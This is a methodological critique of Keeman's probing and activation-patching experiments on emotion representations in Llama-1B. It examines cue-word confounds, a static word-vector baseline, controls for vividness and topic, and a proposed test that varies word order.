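Keeman's patching evidence for two mechanisms is hard to interpret. He copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on the keyword-free scenes. Patches from a different emotion succeeded in all 17 cases, and patches from the same emotion in up to 7 of 8. He takes this to mean that the patch transfers a general signal of emotional significance, which helps the model name the scene's own emotion. But he defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the source text. By that definition, a successful patch from a rage text into a grief scene has transferred rage, which would be evidence against his interpretation.

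### Whether situations supply cue words

The scenes avoid words like "grief" but include words like "urn", which probably occurs more often near words for loss than near words for joy. A probe could learn this association without any information about what has happened at the table. Keeman's dictionary has only about 20 to 25 terms for each emotion, so a text can have no matches and still contain many related words. A better baseline would be a classifier trained on word counts or static word vectors from the same scenes.

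*World Properties without World Models* (2026) applied a static word-vector baseline to a similar experiment. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion. One story about desperation featured a man facing arrest who had lost his job and his wife. The original stories weren't available, so the paper tested the procedure on new ones. Averages of static word vectors were enough to decode the emotions, including in stories on new topics, and the vectors of the emotion words alone reproduced most of this result. This shows that a text can carry word associations with an emotion even when emotion words are banned, but it doesn't show that Claude relies on those associations.

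Keeman's strongest control tests whether the probe might have detected vivid writing, since the emotional scenes were more vivid than the neutral texts. He wrote 24 detailed but unemotional descriptions, for example of watchmaking and tidal flats, and applied the trained probe to them. At layer 10 of Llama-1B, the probe classified none of these descriptions as emotional. It gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes. This is good evidence that the probe wasn't detecting vividness. But Keeman deliberately left out human stakes, danger and urgency, so the descriptions also lack the words that usually accompany those themes.

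The control gives a hint that the models use more than vocabulary. At layer 0, where Keeman describes the probe as effectively a word counter, the average probability was 0.32, and some neutral descriptions scored above 0.5. The average fell below 0.17 by layer 7, so later layers removed some of these false positives. But even at layer 0 the average was well below 0.5, so word statistics already seem to have separated many of the texts. Keeman calls layer 0 the token embeddings, but the final colon has the same embedding after every text, so the layer 0 figures probably come from the first block's output or from other tokens.

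Topic is another possible cue. If bereavement scenes appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can recognise grief from words about funerals. Keeman tested whether scenes about the same emotion resemble each other across topics. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction, but with only 12 scenes per emotion they had little power. Training the probe on two topics and testing it on the third would be more informative. Only Keeman himself checked which emotions the scenes convey to human readers, a limitation he acknowledges.

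Removing more words can't settle the question, because any description of a sad event needs words that tend to occur in sad texts. A better test would keep the words and change what happened. "The dog we thought had died was alive" and "The dog we thought was alive had died" contain the same words, and neither contains an opinion word. If a model's sentiment value is more positive for the first sentence, the model must have used word order, as with the rearranged sentences about Marlow. The test would suit BERT as well as Llama, and patching between the two sentences could show where in the model the difference arises.
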